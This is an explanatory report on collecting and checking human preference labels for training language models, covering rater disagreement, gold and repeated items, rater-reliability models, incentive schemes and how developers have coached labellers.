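The format of the question can also produce disagreements that look like mistakes. In 2023, Bansal, Dang and Grover reported in *Peering Through Preferences* that preferences inferred from ratings of single answers conflicted with rankings of the same answers about 60% of the time.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) examined this by having the same people use both formats. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer in each pair or said neither was better.

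A rater's paired choice matched the preference implied by the same rater's separate scores only 60% of the time. Two different raters making paired choices matched 59% of the time. On weighted κ, raters agreed somewhat more with themselves (0.50) than with each other (0.40). Most of the mismatches within a rater were mild. In 28% of all cases, the rater had a preference in one format and none in the other, and in 12% the rater reversed their preference.

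Which items were difficult also depended on the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two raters were at least three points apart on it, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25. A manager therefore can't conclude from one disagreement between labellers that a pair is inherently difficult.

Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the format. Some raters would presumably have changed their answers anyway. The instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, which probably increased disagreement in both formats.

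A project that gives feedback on paired choices should also get its reference judgements from paired choices. If an expert separately scores two answers 4 and 3, a labeller who says that neither is better has not clearly made a mistake. It makes more sense to question a labeller who strongly prefers the answer that the expert scored lower.

### When the experts disagree

Managers often use an expert's answer as the standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested how well this works in psychiatry. Three certified psychiatrists practised with a scoring guide for 90 minutes, then independently scored 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. They gave each answer eight scores from 1 to 5, covering qualities such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

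The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scores, and Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Even when the three psychiatrists' scores were averaged, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.56. They disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicide. Some of the correlations may be low because the answers varied little. On severity of harm, for instance, the psychiatrists' averages were between 3.9 and 4.7, where 5 means no foreseeable harm.

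Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", where Krippendorff's α was −0.203. Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Rater A mostly gave scores of 3 to 5. α can be negative because raters use different parts of the scale, even if they don't rank the answers in opposite orders. If two raters gave every answer a 4 and a third gave every answer a 2, α would be about −0.5, although no rater ranked any answer above another.

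In interviews, Rater C said an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that more training or discussion can't resolve.

The scoring guide may have caused some of the disagreement, however. Its description of a 2 combines two faults, lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that lacks a disclaimer but avoids diagnosis and treatment has only one of these faults, so both a 2 and a higher score are defensible. Asking about disclaimers and overstepping separately would remove that problem. The psychiatrists would then be judging the same thing, even if they still disagreed about whether every answer needs a disclaimer.

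We should also be cautious about the explanation because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how consistent each psychiatrist's scoring was. Jafari and colleagues also describe Rater C as seeing the most potential harm, but in their scoring guide high scores mean low harm, and Rater C gave the highest scores on both harm questions. Rater C therefore apparently saw the least harm, which makes it harder to explain Rater C's scores as the result of one consistently strict outlook.

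The scores of three American-trained psychiatrists show the danger of using one expert as the standard, though three people can't represent the whole profession. Rater C, who has eight years of clinical experience, would fail almost every item on boundaries if Rater A's scores were the reference, and Rater A would do as badly against Rater C's. A short-term labeller measured against either one would mostly learn that psychiatrist's policy.

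A safer approach is to have at least two experts label a sample independently and to calculate their agreement on each criterion. Items on which they agree for the same reasons can serve as references for feedback. Where they disagree, the developer can choose a policy, but managers should present it to workers as a project rule rather than as the medically correct answer. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they begin and recording it with their scores, so that developers know whose judgement they are using.

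### Sorting one comparison

Dsouza and Kovatchev reproduce a comparison in which a user asks how to steal a car, receives two refusals and replies, "I don't care." Answer A repeats that stealing cars is illegal and dangerous, then suggests using Uber or Lyft. Answer B repeats that it is illegal and adds that everyone would be better off if people followed the law. Suppose two labellers, Ana and Ben, are following a guideline to prefer "the more helpful and harmless answer", and Ana chooses A while Ben chooses B.

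The manager first checks how long Ben took and shows him the pair again a few days later with the answers in the opposite order. If he chose in four seconds the first time and now picks A, he was probably not paying attention. The manager hardly needs to message him about one such slip, but should if there is a pattern. If he took his time on both occasions but still switched and can't say why, he may have no settled preference, and the project should let him record a tie.

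Suppose Ben chooses B again. The manager asks both labellers for their reasons without revealing who is in the minority. If Ben says that A helps the user to steal a car, he has misread the answer, and the manager can tell him so. But he may say that B is firmer and that A lets the user off too lightly, while Ana says that A offers a lawful way to travel and B is a lecture. Both descriptions are fair, and the choice doesn't require legal training. They disagree because the guideline doesn't cover how to compare two safe refusals.

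How the manager should handle the disagreement depends on why the developer is collecting the labels. If the aim is to learn what people prefer, both labels should stay in the data, and neither labeller needs correcting. If the developer wants the model to follow a particular policy, the manager can add a rule, such as "when both answers refuse, prefer the one that offers a lawful alternative", and have Ana and Ben relabel this pair and others like it. Ben's original choice shouldn't count against him, because the rule didn't exist when he made it. If he still thinks B is the better answer, the manager can record his objection and ask him to apply the rule anyway. If he then chooses a lecture over a lawful alternative on a new pair, the manager can tell him it was a mistake.

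## Estimating how reliable one rater is

To decide whether a rater needs feedback, different items or closer review, a manager has to estimate how often the rater is wrong. A single mistake isn't enough for that estimate, so the manager has to compare a fair number of the rater's labels with answers fixed in advance, with the rater's own earlier labels for the same items, or with other raters' labels.

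### Gold items

An expert picks items with clear answers, called gold items. The manager mixes them unmarked into the ordinary work and counts how many the rater gets right. Some projects reveal the answers afterwards to teach raters, but a gold item is not much use for measuring a rater who already knows its answer.

Suppose a project wants raters who are right at least 80% of the time, and passes anyone who gets at least 15 of 20 gold items right. If a rater is right with probability q on each item, the chance of exactly k right answers out of n is C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance of passing is the sum of these chances for k from 15 to 20, with n = 20.

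| Rater's true accuracy | Passes with 15 of 20 | Passes with 151 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | 2% | Almost never |
| 60% | 13% | Almost never |
| 70% | 42% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | Almost always |

With 20 items, a rater who meets the standard of 80% accuracy fails about 20% of the time, and one who is right only 70% of the time passes about 42% of the time. If a team has 80 raters at 80% accuracy and 20 at 70%, about 16 of the good raters and 12 of the weak ones would fail, so a manager who dismissed everyone who failed would lose more good raters than weak ones.

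The usual approximation for the number of gold items that holds both errors to 5% is:

n = [1.645 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 200

If one item in ten is gold, the rater has to label 2,000 items before the manager has an answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 labels a week as an illustration. At that rate the labelling takes two weeks, and many short-term workers leave sooner.

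The manager can use fewer gold items by stopping the test as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. With Abraham Wald's sequential test, a standard method from the 1940s, the same two error rates would take about 100 gold items on average. Testing for a larger difference in accuracy reduces the number further. Twenty items with a pass mark of 16 are enough to separate raters who are right 90% of the time from those who are right 60% of the time, with both errors at about 5%. On a short project, gold items are therefore better for catching careless raters than for ranking everyone else.

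All these figures assume that the gold answers are right. If 10% of them are wrong, a rater with 80% accuracy matches only 74% of the gold answers on average, and the chance of failing the 20-item test rises from 20% to 42%.

Gold items must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will save their effort for the gold items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, list this as one of two requirements; the other is that the answer is certain. To find suitable pairs cheaply, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled data and keep the pairs on which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. They suggest that experts then check these pairs. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the dataset's label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs it was most certain about. They describe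 all six as human preference data, but the labels in one, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4.

If gold items are chosen because a reward model is most certain about them, experts should decide the correct labels. A reward model that overrates long answers will be most certain about many pairs in which one answer is much longer, and raters with the same bias would score well if its preferences were used as the correct labels. Even with correct labels, these pairs are easier than average, so a score of 95% on gold items doesn't mean that 95% of the rater's ordinary labels are right.

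Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their gold items on 90 raters from Prolific, who each judged which answer was safer in nine pairs. Two pairs were gold, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. The gold pairs looked like the others for 45 raters, while for the other 45 the same two pairs included an instruction such as "please select Response 2". When the gold pairs looked like the others, raters who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, against 81.1% for those who failed. When the gold pairs included an instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

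Both kinds of check therefore seem to pick out better raters, but the evidence that disguised items do it better is weak. The gap was about four points wider with disguised items, which is less than a third of a question per rater. With seven questions per rater and 45 raters per condition, chance could easily produce that difference. One of the instructed items was also confusing because it told raters to select an answer explaining how to humiliate a former partner online, although the task was to pick the safer answer. A careful rater could have failed that check by following the task's main instructions.

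They recommend a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred. They warn that when the set is small, workers can collude by comparing notes to spot the items that keep coming back.

### Repeated items

A manager can also show a rater some items twice, preferably days apart and with the answers in the opposite order, and count how often the two choices match. This requires no answer key or expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues favour it for preference work because two careful people can reasonably prefer different answers.

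In their model, a rater pays full attention to a share e of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. (They call this share η, a letter that has a different meaning later in this section.) The chance that the two choices match is:

½ + e × (1 − δ) / 2

The term δ allows for wavering, and is the probability that a fully attentive rater still answers at random on one of the two occasions. If δ is 0.1, a rater who always pays attention gives the same answer twice 95% of the time, and one who pays attention to 80% of items does so 86% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with 5% error rates takes about 110 repeated items.

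Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this with having an expert label a sample of the rater's items. The rater matches the expert with probability ½ + e × c / 2, where c measures how clear-cut the pairs are. If p is the probability that an attentive rater prefers answer A and p_e is the probability that the expert does, then c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (p_e − ½) over the pairs.

Suppose both probabilities are 75% on every pair, so that c is 0.25. A fully attentive rater then matches the expert 62.5% of the time, and a rater who is attentive on 80% of items matches 60% of the time. Telling these two raters apart would take about 4,100 inspected labels, compared with about 190 if both probabilities were 95%. An expert therefore learns very little about a rater's effort from disagreeing with them on close calls.

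By this reasoning, repeated items give more information per check whenever 1 − δ is greater than c. Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the errors of any expert check, even one that uses the true preference probabilities. For three of four preference datasets, this limit implies that the expert needs 100 to 500 labels per rater. For the fourth, Skywork, the expert needs far fewer because most pairs have a clear winner. These figures come from the datasets' own preference probabilities or a model's estimates of them, with several assumed cut-offs for what counts as an inattentive rater.

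The advantage depends on δ being small, which is uncertain. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters matched their own earlier judgements only 60% of the time when the question format changed. If attentive raters did as badly on exact repeats, δ would be 0.8 and 1 − δ would be 0.2, less than the 0.25 for the expert check in the example. The comparison is rough, because those raters could also choose ties and the change of format probably caused some of the mismatches. Project staff can estimate δ for their own items by giving repeats to a few people they trust.

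Without such an estimate, a manager can't separate wavering from carelessness. A match rate of 95% could come from a fully attentive rater with a δ of 0.1 or from a rater who never wavers but pays attention to only 90% of items. The formula also assumes that a rater who pays attention to an item the first time will do so the second time. Under that assumption, a rater who never wavers and has a match rate of 90% is paying attention to 80% of items. If lapses instead happen independently on each occasion, the same match rate means attention to about 89% of items, so the formula underestimates the rater's attention.

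Its most serious weakness is that a rater can be perfectly consistent without reading anything. Someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time. The model doesn't account for this because it represents low effort only as random choice. Swapping the order of the answers won't expose the habit either, so the project also needs gold items in which the longer answer is worse.

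### Inferring quality and labels together

When several raters label the same items, a project can estimate their accuracy without an answer key or repeats. The standard method comes from a 1979 article by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It starts with a guess at the right labels, usually the majority vote, and scores each rater against that guess. It then estimates the labels again, giving more weight to the raters who scored better, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

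Suppose Ana, Ben and a third labeller, Cara, each judge the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 47 pairs. Ana is outvoted on 11, Ben on 21 and Cara on 21. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that A and B are equally likely to be right and that each labeller's accuracy is the same whichever is right.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Chance that Ana is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89% | 79% | 79% | 36% |
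| After one round | 88% | 75% | 75% | 46% |
| After two rounds | 88% | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Final estimates | 95% | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The first row scores each labeller against the majority. The 36% comes from converting each accuracy into odds, which are 0.89/0.11 = 8.09 for Ana and 0.79/0.21 = 3.76 each for Ben and Cara. When Ana disagrees with both of them, the odds that they are right are 3.76 × 3.76 / 8.09, or 1.75 to 1, which gives them a 64% chance of being right and her a 36% chance.

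The next round counts each of those 11 pairs as 0.36 of a right answer for Ana and 0.64 each for Ben and Cara. It scores the other pairs the same way, and each rater's average over all 100 pairs becomes their new estimated accuracy. Ben's and Cara's estimates fall relative to Ana's because they agree with each other less often than either agrees with her, as one would expect if she were the reliable one. By the end, Ana's answer outweighs Ben's and Cara's combined. If the method's assumptions hold, its final labels are right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

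The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater instead of a single accuracy. For each possible true label, this table gives the probability that the rater will choose each label. For example, a rater may recognise 98% of safe answers but only 60% of harmful ones. If 10% of the answers in a batch are harmful, that rater is right 94% of the time overall, and this single figure doesn't show that they miss 40% of the harmful answers.

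The main assumption is that raters' errors are independent given the true label. If Ana and Ben both favour long answers and Cara doesn't, their agreement will raise their estimated accuracy and lower hers. The method also needs most raters to be better than chance and enough items to be labelled by more than one rater, so a project that collects one label per item can't use it. If other raters have labelled the same items, the estimate for a rater with 200 labels is based on all 200 items instead of only the 20 with gold labels.

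*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide how strongly a language model should learn from each comparison. Raters can choose A, B or a tie. The method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater and the most probable true preference for each pair, then drops the pairs it classes as ties. Each rater's reliability score is the average of the three probabilities of a correct label in their matrix.

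For each remaining pair, the researchers add up the reliability scores on each side and convert the split into a consistency value s, which is 1 when all the raters who expressed a preference agree and 0 when the sides are equally strong. The pair's weight in training is ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 for positive inputs and λ controls how steeply the weight increases with s. If five equally reliable raters split three to two, s is only 0.03. With λ set to 0.5, that pair gets a weight of 0.53, compared with 0.98 for a unanimous pair. Since s is never negative, even an evenly split pair gets a weight of 0.5, which is at least half the maximum.

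Huang and colleagues, who presented the method at ICML in 2026, report that it reduces noise in the training data and outperforms widely used training methods on alignment benchmarks. These results support using the method to train models, but they don't establish that the reliability scores are fair to individual raters. A rater who always identifies the better answer but never chooses a tie would get 1, 1 and 0 on the three parts of the score, for an average of 0.67. The scores also penalise raters who happen to get many ambiguous pairs, although Huang and colleagues claim they don't. When the method assigns A and B equal probabilities of being right, it counts whichever one the rater picks as half right, which lowers the score of even a very good rater.

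### Adding a term for each rater to the reward model

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability, treats all labellers alike. A version with a reliability term η (eta) for each rater predicts the rater's choice as:

P(rater chooses A) = η × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) × σ(r_B − r_A)

Here η is the probability that the rater reports the underlying preference instead of its opposite. At η = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. At η = 0.5, the rater chooses at random, and below that the rater tends to choose the worse answer.

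Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, trace this approach to Dawid and Skene and to a 2013 ranking method called Crowd-BT. *RE-PO* alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that each label is correct, using the model's current prediction and the rater's current η. The second trains the model with those probabilities as weights and sets each rater's η to the average of the probabilities for that rater's labels.

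In the goldfish example, the reward model gave the poem that follows the letter rule a 90% chance of winning. If a rater with an η of 0.8 picks the other poem, the probability that the label is correct is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%. The training step then weights the rater's label by 0.31 and the opposite label by 0.69, so on balance it pushes the model away from the rater's label.

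Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this one can work with a single label per pair because it compares raters through the model's predictions. But the model is trained on the same raters' labels. The formula fits the data equally well if every reward changes sign and every η becomes 1 − η, so anyone using it has to assume that most raters are better than chance. Cao and colleagues start each η between 0.5 and 1.

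They prove that repeated updates find each rater's true η, but only if the model's preference probabilities are perfectly accurate and the data are unlimited. They also checked this in controlled experiments. Adding the method to four ways of training language models raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, by up to 7.0 percentage points. As with Huang and colleagues' results, better-trained models are only indirect evidence that the method estimated each rater's η correctly.

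Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show how hard it can be to separate the rater's effect from the task's. They want to estimate how attentive ordinary chatbot users are when choosing between two answers. A company can't insert gold items or ask for repeats in this setting, so they take one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often.

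If a user chooses the stronger model's answer 60% of the time, the user may be fully attentive and the stronger model better in 60% of cases, or the user may be attentive only 20% of the time and the stronger model always better (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). More choices from this user can't settle which is true. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate how often the stronger model really is better. With so few pairs, the estimate is imprecise. If experts prefer the stronger model on 30 of 50 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, and at the lower end even a fully attentive user would choose the weaker model more often.

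### When a minority view looks like poor work

These methods assume a single true preference for each pair. Huang and colleagues describe the assumption in their method as a statistical device for combining labels rather than a claim that one answer is objectively right, but a rater with unusual tastes can still be scored as unreliable.

Suppose ten raters label many pairs of answers. In 60% of pairs, one answer is plainly better, and each rater picks it 90% of the time. In the other 40%, both answers are sound, but one is detailed and the other is brief. Eight raters always prefer the detailed answer, and two always prefer the brief one. Dawid and Skene's method will treat the detailed answers as correct, so the eight will appear to be right 94% of the time and the other two only 54%, which is close to chance.

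The rater-specific Bradley–Terry formula would likewise give the two an η of around 0.54. Their labels would then get almost no weight, even on the plain pairs, where they are as good as anyone else. On a pair where the reward model gives the detailed answer a 90% chance of winning, the method would treat their choice of the brief answer as 88% likely to be a mistake and train the model mostly towards the detailed one.

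Repeated items can reveal the difference, because the two raters would make the same choice on every contested pair. They would also do well on gold items drawn from the plain pairs. If a rater has a low inferred score but does well on both checks, the manager should look at the pairs on which the rater disagrees with the others before giving feedback. If those pairs have something in common, such as length or tone, the developer needs to decide whether it has a policy on it. Dropping the raters would settle that question without anyone considering it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels, which suggests that the effect can be large.

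### Paying for good scores

Once a project can check raters, it can pay them according to the results. Both 2025 papers by Liu and colleagues analyse this with a principal–agent model, economists' standard way to study an employer who can't see how hard someone works. The company announces a payment rule, and the rater chooses how hard to work by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The company would do best if it could see effort directly, and the researchers calculate how quickly a payment rule approaches that ideal as the number of checks, n, increases.

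Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with the score. They prove that the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with proportional pay, where n is the number of checks per rater, and that no payment rule can make it shrink faster than 1/n. Increasing the checks from 50 to 200 per rater reduces the shortfall to about 43% of its original size with the bonus and 25% with proportional pay. The bonus does worse because a rater who is sure to pass can ease off until the score is close to the pass mark, where luck matters more. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the bonus result to a wider class of tests, but point out that a pass mark gives a company clearer control over raters' effort.

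The proofs assume that raters dislike risk and respond to pay exactly as the model predicts. If they were indifferent to risk, a single check would be enough, because only average pay would matter to them. Liu, Wang and colleagues illustrate their results with simulations. The Prolific experiment offered every rater the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Bonuses for consistency are particularly risky, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would earn the full bonus without any effort.

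### Payment by comparison with peers

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their labels relate to those of other raters, so it needs no gold items or repeats. The simplest version pays Ana whenever her label matches Ben's on the same item. This rewards her for guessing Ben's choice, so if she prefers B but expects most people to prefer A, she can expect to earn more by choosing A.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better rule in 2005. The system uses Ana's label to predict Ben's and pays her according to the prediction's accuracy. Suppose raters choose A on 80% of one type of pair. In past data, when one rater chose A, another did so 85% of the time, and when one chose B, another chose A 60% of the time. The system therefore puts the probability that Ben chooses A at 0.85 if Ana chose A and 0.60 if she chose B. It pays her 1 minus the squared error, counting Ben's choice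 as 1 for A and 0 for B.

If Ana prefers B and believes these figures, she thinks there is a 60% chance that Ben will choose A. Reporting B earns her 0.76 on average and reporting A earns her about 0.70, so she does better by answering honestly even though A is the more popular answer. But this only works if she believes her own preference is a clue to Ben's. If she knows her taste is unusual and still expects him to choose A 85% of the time, she earns 0.81 by reporting B and 0.87 by reporting A, so the rule rewards her for hiding a minority view.

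A rater also earns more by being honest only if the other raters are honest. If all the raters agree to choose A on every pair, each earns 0.98 without reading the answers, compared with an average of 0.85 for honest work.

Later designs make it harder for raters to earn rewards by all giving the same answer every time. A 2013 mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh rewards two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts their rate of agreement across different items. If everyone always chooses A, both rates are 100% and nobody earns anything. If honest raters agree on 73% of shared items and A and B are equally common, the score is 0.73 − 0.50, or 0.23.

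Raters can still game peer comparison by following something they can all see. If they always choose the longer answer, they agree on every shared item but on only half of the comparisons across different items, for a score of 0.50, more than twice what honest raters earn. They may not need to talk to each other to do this, since length is an obvious shortcut. A manager who pays by peer comparison still needs gold items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and must pay enough for correct answers on those items to outweigh what raters gain from the shortcut.

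## Giving feedback to preference labellers

Developers who have described how they give feedback to preference labellers mostly follow the same routine. Labellers practise on shared pairs and hear why their answers were right or wrong. After that, they can ask questions, reviewers check their work at intervals, and everyone receives each change to the guideline. No published experiment appears to have tested this routine on preference pairs by giving feedback to only some labellers. The evidence for it comes from developers' own reports and from experiments with other kinds of crowd work.

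### The routine and its choices

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of feedback to labellers, who in this case compared short summaries of Reddit posts for OpenAI. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers, discussed disagreements and drafted instructions for a larger group. This order exposes vague rules before dozens of people have learned to interpret them differently.

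Stiennon and colleagues gave new labellers a paid training round on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, labellers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the labellers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Using one round for both training and selection is efficient, but it makes it hard to tell how much the labellers learned.

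The manager also has to decide whose answers count as correct, and one researcher's choices are too unreliable to be the standard. On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4 points). If every pair of summaries had a right answer and errors were independent, each researcher would be right about 84% of the time and the labellers about 90%. Of the 23 disagreements in every 100 comparisons, the researcher would be wrong in about 14 and the labeller in about 9. The margins of error are wide enough that the true split could be even, but a manager who sent out all 23 as corrections would still be passing on many of the researchers' mistakes. This is another reason to take reference answers only from pairs on which two experts agree.

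A useful correction includes the rule as well as the answer. For the two refusals to help a car thief, it might read: "The reference choice is A. Both answers refuse, but under our rule a refusal that offers a lawful alternative is better." Software can show this immediately on practice pairs. On ordinary work, someone first has to find the mistake, so the correction arrives later. Stiennon and colleagues also showed labellers the cases on which they had disagreed with each other. This needs no answer key, but a disagreement may not be an error, so it is better to send such cases as questions than as corrections.

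Labellers also need somewhere to ask questions. Stiennon and colleagues ran a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally made video calls to individual labellers. It helps to answer questions in a shared room, where everyone can see the answer, because a private answer leaves one labeller following a rule that the others have never seen. However, labellers may also use the room to discuss pairs that some of them haven't judged yet. The researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so agreement after discussion is weak evidence of independent judgement. A simple precaution is to allow discussion of a pair only after everyone assigned to it has judged it.

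For regular review, Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's comparisons from a shared pool and gave most of the others to only one labeller each. A labeller who does 1,000 comparisons a week would see perhaps 150 shared pairs. At an agreement rate of 73%, the margin of error on 150 pairs is about 7 points, and two weeks could differ by 10 points by chance. Weekly figures are therefore useful for finding pairs to discuss, but too noisy for telling labellers that they have improved or slipped. Sharing pairs also reduces the number of different pairs that get labelled. If ten such labellers all judge the same 150 pairs, the project gets 8,650 different pairs from its 10,000 labels.

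Reviews and questions will reveal gaps in the guideline. The manager should send each change to all the labellers at the same time, with its date and an example, and decide whether to relabel the older pairs it affects. Relabelling is expensive, but if the old labels stay, the reward model is trained on labels that follow two versions of the guideline. Agreement figures from before and after the change aren't comparable, since a clearer rule can raise agreement even if the labellers are no more careful.

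### What three early projects reported

OpenAI's next well-known project of this kind, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), covered a much wider range of requests. The researchers hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and emphasized screening more. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, and write good answers to sensitive requests. Those who passed were onboarded and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

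Anthropic did far less coaching. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues picked MTurk workers whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and kept in touch through Slack and email, mainly to make sure the pay was fair and to hear about problems.

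| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Speed and agreement with researchers in a paid training round | Tests of flagging, ranking and writing | Quality of workers' conversations |
| Coaching | Explained answers, disagreements shown, chat room, office hours, calls | Onboarding, instructions, chat room | General guidance, Slack and email |
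| Monitoring | Shared pool, checks by researchers, dismissal of the weakest | Agreement among labellers | Agreement checked afterwards |
| Agreement with researchers | 77% on one subset, about 73% over the training data | Used in screening | About 63% |
| Agreement among labellers | 72% in the training data | 72.6% | Not used to select workers |

The 14-point gap between 77% and 63% may not be due to coaching, because the projects also differed in their tasks, workers and selection methods. Judging whether a short summary is faithful to a post is a narrower task than judging open-ended conversations. Difficulty and individual skill alone can produce a gap of this size. Within the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

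Comparing the project with OpenAI's earlier work doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either. Stiennon and colleagues introduced regular feedback because labellers in a previous project had judged the quality of summaries differently from the researchers. At the same time, they switched to sending labellers large batches of comparisons instead of collecting labels while the model trained, and they dismissed the lowest performers throughout the project.

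The figures from Ouyang and colleagues are another reason not to treat agreement as a measure of good management. A separate group of labellers who had not been screened agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. This shows that an agreement rate can change for reasons that have little to do with how a project picks or coaches its workers, though it doesn't mean that screening was harmful.

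Higher agreement with researchers didn't reliably give OpenAI a better reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of workers who agreed with the researchers less, the model didn't improve. Taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This gain is a useful benchmark for any feedback programme, because a project could spend the same money on more labels per pair instead.

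### More recent accounts

Little more has been made public since then. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) as the largest recent releases of such data.

Labellers for *HelpSteer2-Preference* wrote a justification for each choice, so a reviewer can respond to their reasons as well as their choices. When the researchers had a language model sort the justifications, about 90% mentioned qualities related to those in the guidance, such as correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user. The researchers took this as a sign that telling labellers to focus on substance had worked. But they had no comparison group without the guidance, and labellers who know which reasons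 a project wants can choose the longer answer and then give those reasons. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the justifications with the choices. If a labeller always cites correctness but picks the longer answer on 90% of pairs, the feedback should be about length.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a paper on a safety dataset, describes feedback that passed through a vendor. Seventy full-time workers labelled answers to harmful questions for the company AIJet, which trained them and collected the workers' own questions. AIJet and the researchers discussed the workers' questions almost daily between April and May. The researchers inspected batches and required 90% agreement before accepting them. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

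This is the largest improvement in any of these reports, and coaching may well have contributed to it. But the researchers also traced many of the disagreements to criteria that were too simple, especially on whether an answer had to be correct to count as harmless. A better definition would raise agreement on its own, as would practice or a 90% rule that gave the vendor a strong reason to produce matching labels.

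Developers who buy preference data can delay feedback to labellers. Lambert warns that if a developer can't easily add new data to its training process, the developer will be slow to learn what the vendor needs to know to improve collection. On a six-week contract, a labeller could finish half the work before hearing that the first batch was poor.

### Experiments on other crowd tasks

Researchers have tested feedback in controlled experiments on tasks that share some features with preference labelling. In the review-writing experiment by Dow and colleagues, workers who assessed their own reviews and workers who received an expert's assessment both produced better work than workers who had no assessment. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) reports that both kinds of assessment encouraged workers to revise. *The Challenge of Variable Effort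 Crowdsourcing*, discussed below, adds that workers assessed by the expert tended to revise more.

Since self-assessment takes none of an expert's time, a project should try a checklist first. For preference pairs, the checklist could cover whether each answer follows every instruction and whether the labeller has checked its main factual claim. But part of the gain may have come from the chance to revise, which the third group didn't have.

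*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* used gold items to test feedback without revision. MTurk workers drew boxes around the faces in photographs that contained 1 to 14 of them. Some workers got a gold image at regular intervals, about one task in five. They learned that it was gold only after submitting it, when the screen showed the correct boxes, the faces they had missed and a score for each box. They couldn't go back and correct the image.

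The score measured how well workers' boxes overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, with 0 for any face they missed.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 73.7 |
| Feedback at the start only | 75.5 |
| Feedback at regular intervals | 75.5 |
| Frequent feedback at first, then less often | 75.7 |
| Regular feedback with a bonus for accuracy | 74.7 |
| Feedback with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

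Feedback was therefore associated with a gain of about two points, or about three times that when workers could see a running score, earn bonuses and lose access after repeated failures. Part of the larger gain may reflect selection. Even in the simpler conditions, many workers left after a few tasks, which the researchers welcomed as a sign that the checks had deterred some people. Workers in those conditions also read a warning that poor results could lose them future tasks, so the two-point gain isn't purely the effect of information.

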